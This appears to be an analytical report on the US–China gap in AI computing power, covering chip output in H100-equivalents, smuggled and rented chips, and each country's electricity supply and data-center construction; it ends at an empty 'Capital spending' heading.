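Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, measured in H100-equivalents. The gap between the United States and China is smaller, roughly five to tenfold by most estimates, because China has also bought, smuggled and rented many American chips.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

The conversion is

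H100e = number of chips × (chip's FLOP/s ÷ H100's FLOP/s)

Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in dense FP8 arithmetic, in which the H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOP/s. An Ascend 950 reaches 1,000 TFLOP/s, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C lacks FP8, so its ratio of about 0.79 is based on 16-bit arithmetic, in which the H100 reaches 989 TFLOP/s. At these ratios, Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs equals about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with 541,000 from the 950s and 340,000 from the 910Cs.

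The number format used for the comparison can change how much of an H100 a chip counts as. Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590, counts as 0.26 of an H100 by its reported 8-bit rate and 0.35 by its reported 16-bit rate. Specifications for variants of the Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI uses a range for that chip.

All of this is still peak arithmetic. Estimating what a group of chips can actually do takes two more corrections:

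effective H100s = H100e × share of chips in service × (utilisation ÷ an H100's utilisation on the same work)

Suppose an operator owns 100,000 910Cs, or 79,000 H100e, and 5 per cent of them are out of service. That leaves 95,000 working chips, or 75,000 H100e. If they train at 30 per cent MFU, about what Meituan reportedly achieved, and H100s would reach 40 per cent, they match 56,000 H100s in training. In the 2025 tests, the 910C reached 89 per cent of an H100's decode throughput. At that rate, the 95,000 working chips would match 85,000 H100s in decode.

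Epoch AI says the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. It can be far off for inference, and Nvidia's H20 is the clearest case. The H20, made for the Chinese market, has only 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, at 4 TB/s against 3.35. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. By memory bandwidth, they equal 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, says in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at serving models.

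How the H20 compares with the H100 depends on how many users each chip serves at once. For an eight-bit model, and counting only parameter reads as memory traffic, the roofline formula makes an H20 equivalent to 1.2 H100s for up to 37 users. The figure falls to 0.44 at 100 users and to 0.15 from about 300 users, the same as in the H100e count.

H100e also seems to undervalue Ascends for inference. It counts a 950DT as 22 per cent of a B200, but if the rival chip in DeepSeek's service is a B200, the 950DT achieved a third to two-fifths of its throughput there. H100e does, however, miss part of the recent improvement in the leading systems. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long, multi-step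 tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while eight-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Most of the chips behind that growth were American designs.

### A year's output

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Huawei's estimated 880,000 H100e is 3.8 per cent of that, and the share reaches only 6 per cent even at the high end of Huawei's range and the low end of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip does 6.6 times as much arithmetic.

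Nvidia's total depends heavily on how fast it can produce Rubin. An average of 3.9 H100e per chip implies roughly 1.3 million Rubins, each worth almost nine H100s, with B300s making up most of the rest. Those Rubins would provide about half the year's compute. If Nvidia made only B300s, its total would be about 15 million H100e and Huawei's share would be 6 per cent.

Huawei's share is also somewhat higher on other measures. With the same mix of chips, Nvidia's output in BF16 would be about 17 million H100e, and Huawei's share would be 5 per cent. By memory bandwidth, all 1.5 million Ascends equal about 1.15 million H100s, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's published bandwidth figure of 1.4 per cent covers only Ascends with Chinese HBM. On these measures, Nvidia's lead is 18 or 19 times rather than 26.

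Estimates for 2025 differ more widely, even though the year is over. Epoch AI collected figures from the US Commerce Department, Bloomberg, the brokerage Bernstein and SemiAnalysis, and chose a total close to the SemiAnalysis figure because that analysis was the most detailed. The table converts each estimate at 0.34 H100e per 910B and 0.77 per 910C, roughly the averages in Epoch AI's model for that year.

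| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – | 230,000 (910C only) |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. If so, its figure is some indication of how much Huawei still depended on foreign parts, but a poor measure of how many chips Chinese buyers received. Bernstein's total is an eighth lower than Epoch AI's in units but a quarter lower in compute, because Bernstein assumes more of the chips were older 910Bs.

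McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, calling the figure "very aggressive" and double the highest public estimate. SemiAnalysis had already published a similar number, and 800,000 is now close to the central estimate. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because even that many Ascends came to only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's compute that year. For 2026, McGuire assumed two million Ascends, half a million more than Epoch AI does, and still arrived at 4 per cent.

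Other Chinese companies add little to Huawei's output. Cambricon sold about 110,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025, or 29,000 H100e. The company aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Bloomberg. If all were 590s, they would equal about 130,000 H100e, or 15 per cent of Huawei's output. The total would be somewhat higher if many were the newer 690.

### Why Nvidia's output is not American capacity

Nvidia sells worldwide, so a count of American capacity has to exclude chips sold abroad. Each chip sold to China adds to China's total and is no longer available to an American buyer. Nvidia's H200 does as much arithmetic as the H100, so 880,000 H200s would give China as much compute as Huawei's entire output in 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that approving exports of the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip proposed for China, would cut the American compute advantage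 to less than four times. In its most aggressive scenario, which also includes comparable chips from every other American supplier, China would have slightly more compute than the United States.

Comparing Nvidia with Huawei leaves out the large numbers of chips American companies have that Nvidia didn't make. Google designs its own TPUs, and the American firm Broadcom handles their physical design and production. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, worth 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice what Huawei will produce in the entire year. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips, worth a little over 900,000 H100e.

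By the end of 2025 the five largest American cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, almost 4 million of that in TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The 5 per cent figure excludes smuggled and rented chips.

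Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page has the newest national count, from October 2026. It estimates that, since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which may capture some smuggled chips that ownership data miss, because Chinese customs can record the arrival of a server that left another country illegally.

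MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based on data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, still uses older figures that give the United States 75 per cent of AI computing power and China 15 per cent. These shares probably come from Epoch AI's database of known AI supercomputers, which covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese data in that series cover only verified systems and are a lower bound.

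### China's installed stock

In the spring of 2026, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk tried to count every accelerator available to Chinese users, from every source, and got a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
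| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's compute, because the sellers are public companies. H20s provide almost half of the imported compute, and H800s provide another quarter. Among Chinese chips, Huawei's account for 78 per cent of the compute. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes second with 470,000 chips, but they are equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. Many of the Chinese chips contain foreign dies and memory.

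Zakaria didn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired, and neither does Epoch AI in its sales data. Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years. The omission probably matters little so far. Even if every A100, A800 and comparable AMD chip that China bought legally had stopped working, the total would fall by less than 4 per cent. Working chips that are idle or not yet installed may be a larger problem.

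### Smuggled chips

Of the 452,000 H100e of smuggled compute in this count, 140,000 comes from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. The other 312,000 comes from ChinaTalk's own simulation for 2025. The simulation's result was 240,000 before prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of equipment, so this single case raised the estimate by 30 per cent.

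Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) arrives at a higher figure, 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods:

- The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100e. It reduces this for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up for cases that nobody detected. The median assumption is that a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gives about 530,000 H100e.
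- The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds something for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives about 700,000 H100e.

The first method depends on very few cases. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100e of the alleged total and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for about 111,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from the difference between the number of chips the company imported and the number that appear in its data centers, and some of the missing chips may not be in China.

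Epoch AI's estimate of the compute from smuggled chips is 47 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. Its chip count is 23 per cent higher. The assumption seems reasonable, since the *Financial Times* found in 2025 that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the grey market and widely available.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If all of the $3.2 billion difference were spent on AI servers, it would buy about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used individual shipping records to identify 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips, worth only $13.4 million in total. It says this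 almost certainly understates the true volume.

Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones. Nvidia doesn't service them, and ChinaTalk questions how many are usable in large clusters.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent accelerators in other countries, which American law generally permits. Rented compute is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible range at 670,000 to 9 million H100e and suggests that the lower figure is closer to the truth if press reports are accurate. The upper bound is an estimate of the cloud capacity left after American AI laboratories have taken their share.

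In one of the publicly known deals, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 34,000 H100e, or 3 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rentals. Most of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia, where the largest project is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in the Malaysian state of Johor.

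The distance to these data centers probably doesn't make them unsuitable for large training runs, although ChinaTalk argues that it does. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, but not with engineers in Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a greater obstacle than distance.

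Whether to count rented chips depends on the question. They help Chinese developers train models, but they aren't in China, and the US government could restrict access to them. Many also belong to American companies and already appear in American ownership totals. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's estimate falls to 1.8 million H100e. Replacing its smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's raises the total to about 2.0 million.

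### Counting demand instead of chips

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI services need and also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. The calculation has four steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services need 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Inference chips are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so serving this demand takes 431,000 H100e.
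3. Training takes another 128,000 H100e, which brings the minimum to 558,000.
4. Only about 20 per cent of all the chips China has acquired are working at any given moment, so the whole stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million.

Zakaria and Corvino didn't compare results until they had finished, and ChinaTalk treats their agreement as a sign that the estimates may be roughly right. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last step multiplies the total by five to reflect 20 per cent utilisation, a figure based on conversations and common guesses. Utilisation of 30 per cent would give 1.9 million, and 10 per cent would give 5.6 million.

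The method also seems to count some idle time twice. The 128,000 training chips already allow for clusters that train for only four months a year, but the 20 per cent also allows for training chips that sit idle between runs. The same applies to inference chips, whose idle time is already included in the 55 per cent. Removing the overlap would lower the final figure, possibly by a lot. Corvino's estimate of the workload is therefore more useful than the total. It suggests that Chinese AI services could have run on well under a million H100e if the right chips had been in the right places.

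### Official figures and Huawei's own count

The Chinese government publishes national totals too. In a comment on ChinaTalk's article, a reader cites a speech on a government website that put China's AI computing power at 1,590,000 PFLOP/s, or 1,590 EFLOP/s, at the end of 2025. The number format determines how many H100s this represents:

- In FP16, 1,590 EFLOP/s ÷ 989 TFLOP/s = 1.6 million H100e.
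- In FP8, 1,590 EFLOP/s ÷ 1,979 TFLOP/s = 0.8 million H100e.

The official total seems more likely to be in FP16, which would make it 1.6 million H100e. That falls between ChinaTalk's count of about 1.4 million for legal imports and Chinese-made chips alone and the 1.8 million that includes smuggled chips. A total of 0.8 million would leave a large part of the legal imports and Chinese-made chips unaccounted for.

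But the agreement could be a coincidence. The figure is cited without a format or any indication of whether it uses the doubled "sparse" ratings. It is also unclear whether officials included smuggled chips, small or old accelerators, or idle machines.

Huawei's claim in September 2026 to have deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of the CloudMatrix generation provides another check. If each has 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs, or about 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei had made almost a million 910Cs by then. The supernodes would hold about 40 per cent of those chips, and the rest would be in ordinary servers, in storage or on their way to customers.

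This is compatible with Epoch AI's production estimate but doesn't confirm it. Some customers may have bought supernodes with fewer than 384 chips. Even the Commerce Department's low figure for 2025 could be right if Huawei made 50,000 910Cs in 2024, 200,000 in 2025 and 134,000 by September 2026.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page, which draws on satellite images and company disclosures, estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, so Colossus 2 must have the equivalent of almost 1.2 million H100s. Colossus 2 alone therefore has more compute than all the Chinese-made accelerators in ChinaTalk's count, and more than Huawei will produce in 2026.

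### The ratio on each measure

The table compares China and the United States on each measure. The rows for installed compute use Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Measure | American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei, FP8 | 23 million H100e | 0.88 million | 26 (at least 17) |
| The same output by memory bandwidth | about 21 million H100s | about 1.15 million | 18 |
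| Compute owned, without smuggled chips | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 |
| Compute owned, with smuggled chips | 71% (five companies) | 7–13% | 5–11 |
| Compute located in each country | 72% | about 10% | 7 (5–9) |
| Compute each side can use, including rentals | about 17 million H100e | 2.8 million | 6 (3–10) |
| Known supercomputers | 75% | 15% | 5 |

The range for compute located in each country adds Epoch AI's low and high smuggling estimates to ChinaTalk's figures for legal and Chinese-made chips. The row that includes rentals uses ChinaTalk's assumption that American users have access to all the compute that Chinese users don't. This overstates the American total, because European and other companies also use some of that compute. The ownership rows understate the American total because they leave out American companies such as xAI and CoreWeave.

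The ratio for chip output is much higher than the ratios for installed compute because China's stock includes American chips accumulated over years, and because Nvidia's production has grown faster than Huawei's. If Chinese buyers depended on Huawei alone, the gap in installed compute between the two countries would widen towards the gap in output.

The American lead has probably begun to widen already. Adding Huawei's 2026 output to the chips in China at the end of 2025 gives 2.5 to 3.8 million H100e. The world total, with Nvidia's 2026 output and two quarters of TPUs, would be at least 46 million. If 72 per cent of that is in the United States, it will have about 9 to 13 times China's installed compute at the end of 2026, up from 5 to 9 times a year earlier. Any H200s that China imported in 2026, newly smuggled chips and the output of other Chinese designers would reduce the lead.

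## Electricity supply and data-center construction

Huawei will produce about one twenty-sixth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, but China uses two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. Some American technology leaders think the electricity will matter more. The Economist reported in March 2026 that Elon Musk expected China to "far exceed the rest of the world" in AI compute because of its grid. The magazine called China's lead in cheap power the "electron gap". *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race* (Gordon, 2026) and Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US?* also count power among China's main advantages.

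### Generation and data-center demand

A gigawatt (GW) measures power at one moment. One gigawatt running for a full year supplies 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in 2025 | 10,368 TWh | 4,195 TWh |
| Growth in 2026 | 3.7% (January–October) | 1.3–2% (forecasts) |
| Capacity added in 2025 | about 540 GW | 53 GW, including storage |
| Capacity added in 2026 | about 270 GW (January–October) | – |
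| Data-center use in 2024 | 103–144 TWh | about 185 TWh |
| Data-center use in 2030 (forecasts) | 280–800 TWh | about 425 TWh |

China's electricity use grew by roughly 500 TWh in 2025 alone, while the International Energy Agency's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that the United States will add a little over 420 TWh in five years. The 2025 consumption totals come from S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) for China and from government figures in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* for the United States.

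Chinese electricity demand has grown more slowly in 2026 than forecasters expected. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* predicted growth of 5.5 per cent for the year. Demand grew 3.7 per cent in the first ten months, according to 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), a release from the national energy regulator. Growth from July to October was under 2 per cent, partly because the autumn was cooler than in 2025.

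China's generating capacity grew by 16.1 per cent in 2025, to 3,890 GW, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). It reached 4,160 GW by the end of October 2026, according to 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). The American figure of 53 GW comes from a personal blog, Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. US government forecasters expect renewables and batteries to provide all the net growth in American capacity in 2026, according to Electrek.

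Estimates for data centers are less consistent. *广东算力半年用电猛增21%，全国算力耗电年均新增将超千亿度* (林, 2026) reports that Chinese data centers used about 170 TWh in 2025, 18.1 per cent more than the year before, which implies about 144 TWh in 2024. The growth rates in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* imply only 103 TWh for 2024. The China Electricity Council, an industry association, expects 800 TWh by 2030, almost three times what the IEA's growth rate implies. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects only 950 TWh for the whole world. Different definitions can explain part of the gap, but the Council must also expect much faster growth.

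### Rated capacity and steady power

Most of China's new generating capacity is solar and wind, which rarely produce their full rated power. They made up 47.3 per cent of capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 per cent of that year's electricity output, according to China's State Council. Their output averaged about 260 GW, or 16 per cent of their average rated capacity that year. At the same rate, the 434 GW of solar and wind that China added in 2025 would deliver about 70 GW on average, with none from solar at night.

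A data center needs power at all hours, so plants that operators can turn up on demand matter more. China's thermal capacity, mostly coal, grew by 6 per cent in 2025 to just over 1,500 GW (Carbon Brief, *China Briefing 5 February 2026*, 2026), an increase of about 85 GW. China added roughly 400 GW of capacity between June 2025 and June 2026, of which 110 GW was coal, gas, hydro and similar plants that can support the grid (人民日报, *上半年全社会用电量同比增长5.3% 三个视角看电力供需新变化*, 2026).

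The reserve margin is the amount by which available capacity exceeds peak demand. Chinese demand reached a record 1,553 GW in July 2026. Excluding solar and wind, the country had about 2,090 GW of capacity, 35 per cent more than the peak. The true margin is lower, because some plants are always under repair and hydropower depends on rain. Counting solar and wind at their full rating would give a margin of 160 per cent, but they generate little power on a windless evening.

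The margin seems to be growing, since controllable capacity rose by 110 GW in a year and peak demand rose by only 45 GW. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. People's Daily (人民日报) reports that by the end of July 2026, no Chinese province had needed to ration power or ask customers to cut back.

Supplies can still run short locally. A Chinese energy official told state television that some provinces in the east, centre and south could run short in extreme conditions and would then need power from elsewhere, according to 林. Power transfers between provinces and regions reached 278 GW on 14 July. China had regional outages from 2020 to 2022, but supply has been stable since, the South China Morning Post reports. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology who toured the country's AI hubs, said that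 people there "treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025).

The United States has no single comparable margin because its regional grids plan separately. The largest grid, PJM, runs from New Jersey to Chicago. In 2025 it could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

### How much power the chips need

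Patel, Nishball and Xie estimate that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 559 kW, or 1.46 kW per chip including its share of CPUs and switches. The table applies the per-chip figure to Huawei's 2026 output and to the number of Ascends needed to match Nvidia's output of 23 million H100-equivalents.

| | Ascends | Power | Energy in a year | Share of China's 2025 use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output | 1.5 million | 2.2 GW | 19 TWh | 0.2% |
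| Nvidia's output, matched with 910Cs | 29 million | 42 GW | 370 TWh | 3.6% |
| Nvidia's output, matched with Huawei's 2026 mix | 39 million | 57 GW | 500 TWh | 4.8% |

The table excludes cooling and power conversion in the building. Adding 30 per cent for these would raise the first row to 2.8 GW and the last to 74 GW. The last row may be too high, because the 950 contains less silicon than the 910C and could draw less power.

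Running every Ascend chip made in 2026 at full power would take about 3 per cent of the average output of the solar and wind farms China built in 2025. If Huawei made twice as many, China would need only another 2 or 3 GW to run the extra chips. Chips are therefore far scarcer than electricity in 2026.

Electricity would matter much more if China could make enough chips to match Nvidia's output. Running one year's worth of those chips would take as much electricity as China added to its total consumption in 2025. Four years' worth, all still running, would draw about 230 GW and use 2,000 TWh a year, a fifth of China's present consumption. Nvidia's output is growing, so the real figure would be higher. China could perhaps build that much generating capacity, but its AI developers could no longer take power for granted.

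The China Electricity Council forecasts an increase from 170 to 800 TWh, which amounts to 72 GW of additional average demand. It would take about 38 million Ascend chips to use all of that power, or 25 times Huawei's 2026 output. Ordinary servers will use much of the increase, but the forecast still seems to depend on a far larger supply of AI chips than China has now.

The grid also has to deliver the power to one place. A cluster of 256,000 chips would draw about 370 MW, or 485 MW with the allowance for cooling. 林 reports that the local grid company in Shaoguan, a data-center hub in Guangdong province, spent 740 million yuan (about $110 million) on grid works, including at least three substations that can supply 840 megavolt-amperes, roughly 800 MW. That would be enough for one such cluster. The company began planning in 2022 and had the substations running by June 2026, so even in China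 a large grid connection can take years.

### Prices and local subsidies

Sources disagree about whether Chinese industry pays less for power than American industry:

- The IEA found that energy-intensive companies in the European Union paid over twice the American price in 2025 and nearly 50 per cent more than the Chinese price, according to Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026). This implies that the Chinese price was about a third higher than the American one.
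- Bank of America analysts found that industrial bills are on average 30 per cent lower in China, according to The Daily Star.
- IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S.* says that data centers in China can pay less than half what American ones do.

These comparisons cover different customers. The IEA looked at the heaviest industrial users, Bank of America looked at average industrial bills, and the third claim is about the prices some data centers can get. Prices also vary within each country. The safest conclusion is that power is cheap for Chinese data centers in some places, but China has no clear national price advantage over the United States.

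Some of the lowest Chinese electricity prices depend on subsidies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting large data centers' electricity bills by up to half if they used Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware puts the reduced price at about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. If that reflects the full 50% discount, the usual price is about 0.8 yuan (11 cents). The provinces also offer cash incentives large enough to run a data center for about a year. *Il Sole 24 Ore* reports that sites with foreign chips don't qualify.

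Chinese provinces cut large data centers' electricity bills after technology companies complained to regulators about the running costs of domestic chips. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent faced higher bills because Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). Electricity in China is evidently expensive enough that operators care how much their chips use.

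The electricity subsidies are small. A discount of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour saves about $700 a year on an Ascend running constantly, while Epoch AI assumes that the chip costs $20,000. Even if every Ascend made in 2026 received the discount, the subsidy would total about $1.1 billion a year. China can easily afford this, though the discount only moves the cost of the chips' inefficiency from the operators to the provinces.

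### Does power hold back the United States?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published in 2025 by the American think tank CSIS, called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on U.S. computing capacity. Morgan Stanley has forecast that American data centers could be 44 GW short of power within three years, according to IEEE ComSoc.

Getting power to the site is much of the difficulty. Works in Progress describes grids that have to run expensive local plants because they lack lines to bring in cheaper power from further away. Ma writes that utilities hesitate to promise very large supplies because they fear demand could vanish if AI turns out to be a bubble. New power plants can take years because of regulation and equipment shortages, and the Trump administration's opposition to renewables has delayed or ended some projects, according to Energy Connects'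 *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*.

Many developers have responded by planning their own gas-fired plants. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) puts the total capacity of these projects in the United States at 47 GW. The IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 GW of such plants worldwide by 2030. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden swings in load, so it must build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than it uses. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and the resulting shortage means onsite power may be no faster than waiting for the grid.

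Local opposition is growing too. Of 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked near xAI's first large data center after the company installed gas turbines. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale electricity prices in early 2026 were 76 per cent higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports both the Memphis pollution and the price rise, but adds that some observers blame flawed forecasts for the price rise.

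Epoch AI has given the main reply. Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argued in December 2025, in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky makes a similar case and concludes that the United States will "probably" find the electricity:

- American generation has been flat for decades because demand was flat. Inflation-adjusted prices have hardly changed since the early 2000s, which suggests that the country could have built more if it had needed to.
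- Energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can also pay extra for fast or inefficient power.
- xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.
- If data centers cut their yearly energy use by just 0.25 per cent, by partly shutting down at peak times, the grid could free up 76 GW for them. That is equivalent to 22 hours a year at zero load.

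The second argument is the strongest because it explains why companies keep building despite the delays. The xAI example is weaker because it predates the surge in turbine orders. Ostrovsky concedes that if shutting down at peak times were easy, data centers would already do it. However, 林 reports that three groups of data centers in Guangdong have joined a scheme that adjusts their load within minutes as power prices change.

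Epoch AI and the IEA differ widely on how much data-center capacity the United States will build. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centers could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. Running constantly, they would use about 880 TWh a year, twice what the IEA's growth rate implies for all American data centers. The IEA forecasts less partly because it expects bottlenecks, including shortages of memory and chip packaging as well as power.

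American data-center construction has continued rapidly so far. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. But planned capacity far exceeds what is operating. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to have more than 9 GW by 2029.

Power shortages will probably raise American costs and delay some projects, but only extreme shortages would help China catch up. About 96 per cent of the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 would have to sit without power for the rest to have no more computing capacity than Huawei's output. American companies could also install chips in other countries before shortages became that severe.

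### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Most of China's demand for computing comes from the east, where land and clean power are scarce, while the west has plenty of wind and sun but few customers. Through its Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, the government steers data centers towards eight hubs, many of them in the west. These hubs and three newer zones that plan power and computing together hold over 85 per cent of China's AI computing capacity, according to 央视网's *人工智能从“训练为主”转向“训练与推理并重” 数字能源新型负荷爆发式增长* (2026). The official total was 2,450 EFLOP/s at the end of July 2026, compared with 1,590 cited for the end of 2025.

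The hubs are filling up quickly, judging by their electricity use. Data centers in Gui'an, in the south-western province of Guizhou, used 3.37 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, up 41 per cent (央视网's *从前10个月全社会用电量“增”透视中国经济向稳向新行 数字经济正成为新引擎* (2026)). In Zhongwei, in the north-western region of Ningxia, cloud-computing companies' use rose by 82 per cent in the first half of the year. But Gui'an's data centers together drew an average of only about 460 MW, while Meta expects the first phase of a single new American data center to have a capacity of 1.7 GW by early 2028, according to Ostrovsky.

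In places like Ningxia, a developer can connect a data center directly to a nearby solar or wind farm, which avoids long transmission lines and uses power that might otherwise go to waste. However, the supply is unsteady. Chinese solar and wind farms produce an average of 16 per cent of their rated capacity, so a cluster of 256,000 chips would need about 3 GW of rated capacity, plus batteries or grid power for calm nights.

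China builds data centers faster than the United States, but comparisons tend to exaggerate the difference. IEEE ComSoc says Chinese projects can go from planning to operation in months, while American ones take years because of slower permitting and more regulation. Both countries have exceptions, such as xAI's 122-day build in the United States and the four years of grid works in Shaoguan, China. In both countries, the building can go up quickly, and the grid connection often takes longest.

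### Idle centers and scattered ownership

China has also built data centers that few people use. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* (2026) argues that the programme made local governments compete, which led to speculative overbuilding, fragmented infrastructure and many idle centers. It also criticises Musk's prediction that China would generate three times as much electricity as the United States by 2026. China is consuming about 2.5 times as much as the United States this year.

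ChinaTalk roughly estimates that 20 per cent of China's computing capacity is in use. If operators could raise that share to 40 per cent, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country would do twice as much work. Adding enough new chips to get the same increase at the current rate of use would take Huawei two years at its 2026 level of production.

Scattered ownership makes it hard to combine unused capacity across data centers. A developer who needs 50,000 chips for one training run can't assemble them from fifty half-empty centers that have different owners, chips and software and are connected only by slow links. Small centers could be more useful for inference, but someone would still have to adapt the software for each type of chip and find customers.

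Recent electricity data suggest that the newer machines are fairly busy. Internet data services used 89.2 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, up 40.8 per cent, according to China's National Energy Administration. The increase averages 3.5 GW, more than all the Ascend chips made in 2026 would draw at full load, including cooling. Ordinary servers account for some of the increase, and idle servers use power too, but electricity use probably wouldn't grow this fast if most of the new equipment were idle. Old centers with unsuitable chips may well be empty while new ones fill up, which would also explain why Huawei can't meet demand for its chips even though China has spare data centers.

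### Capital spending

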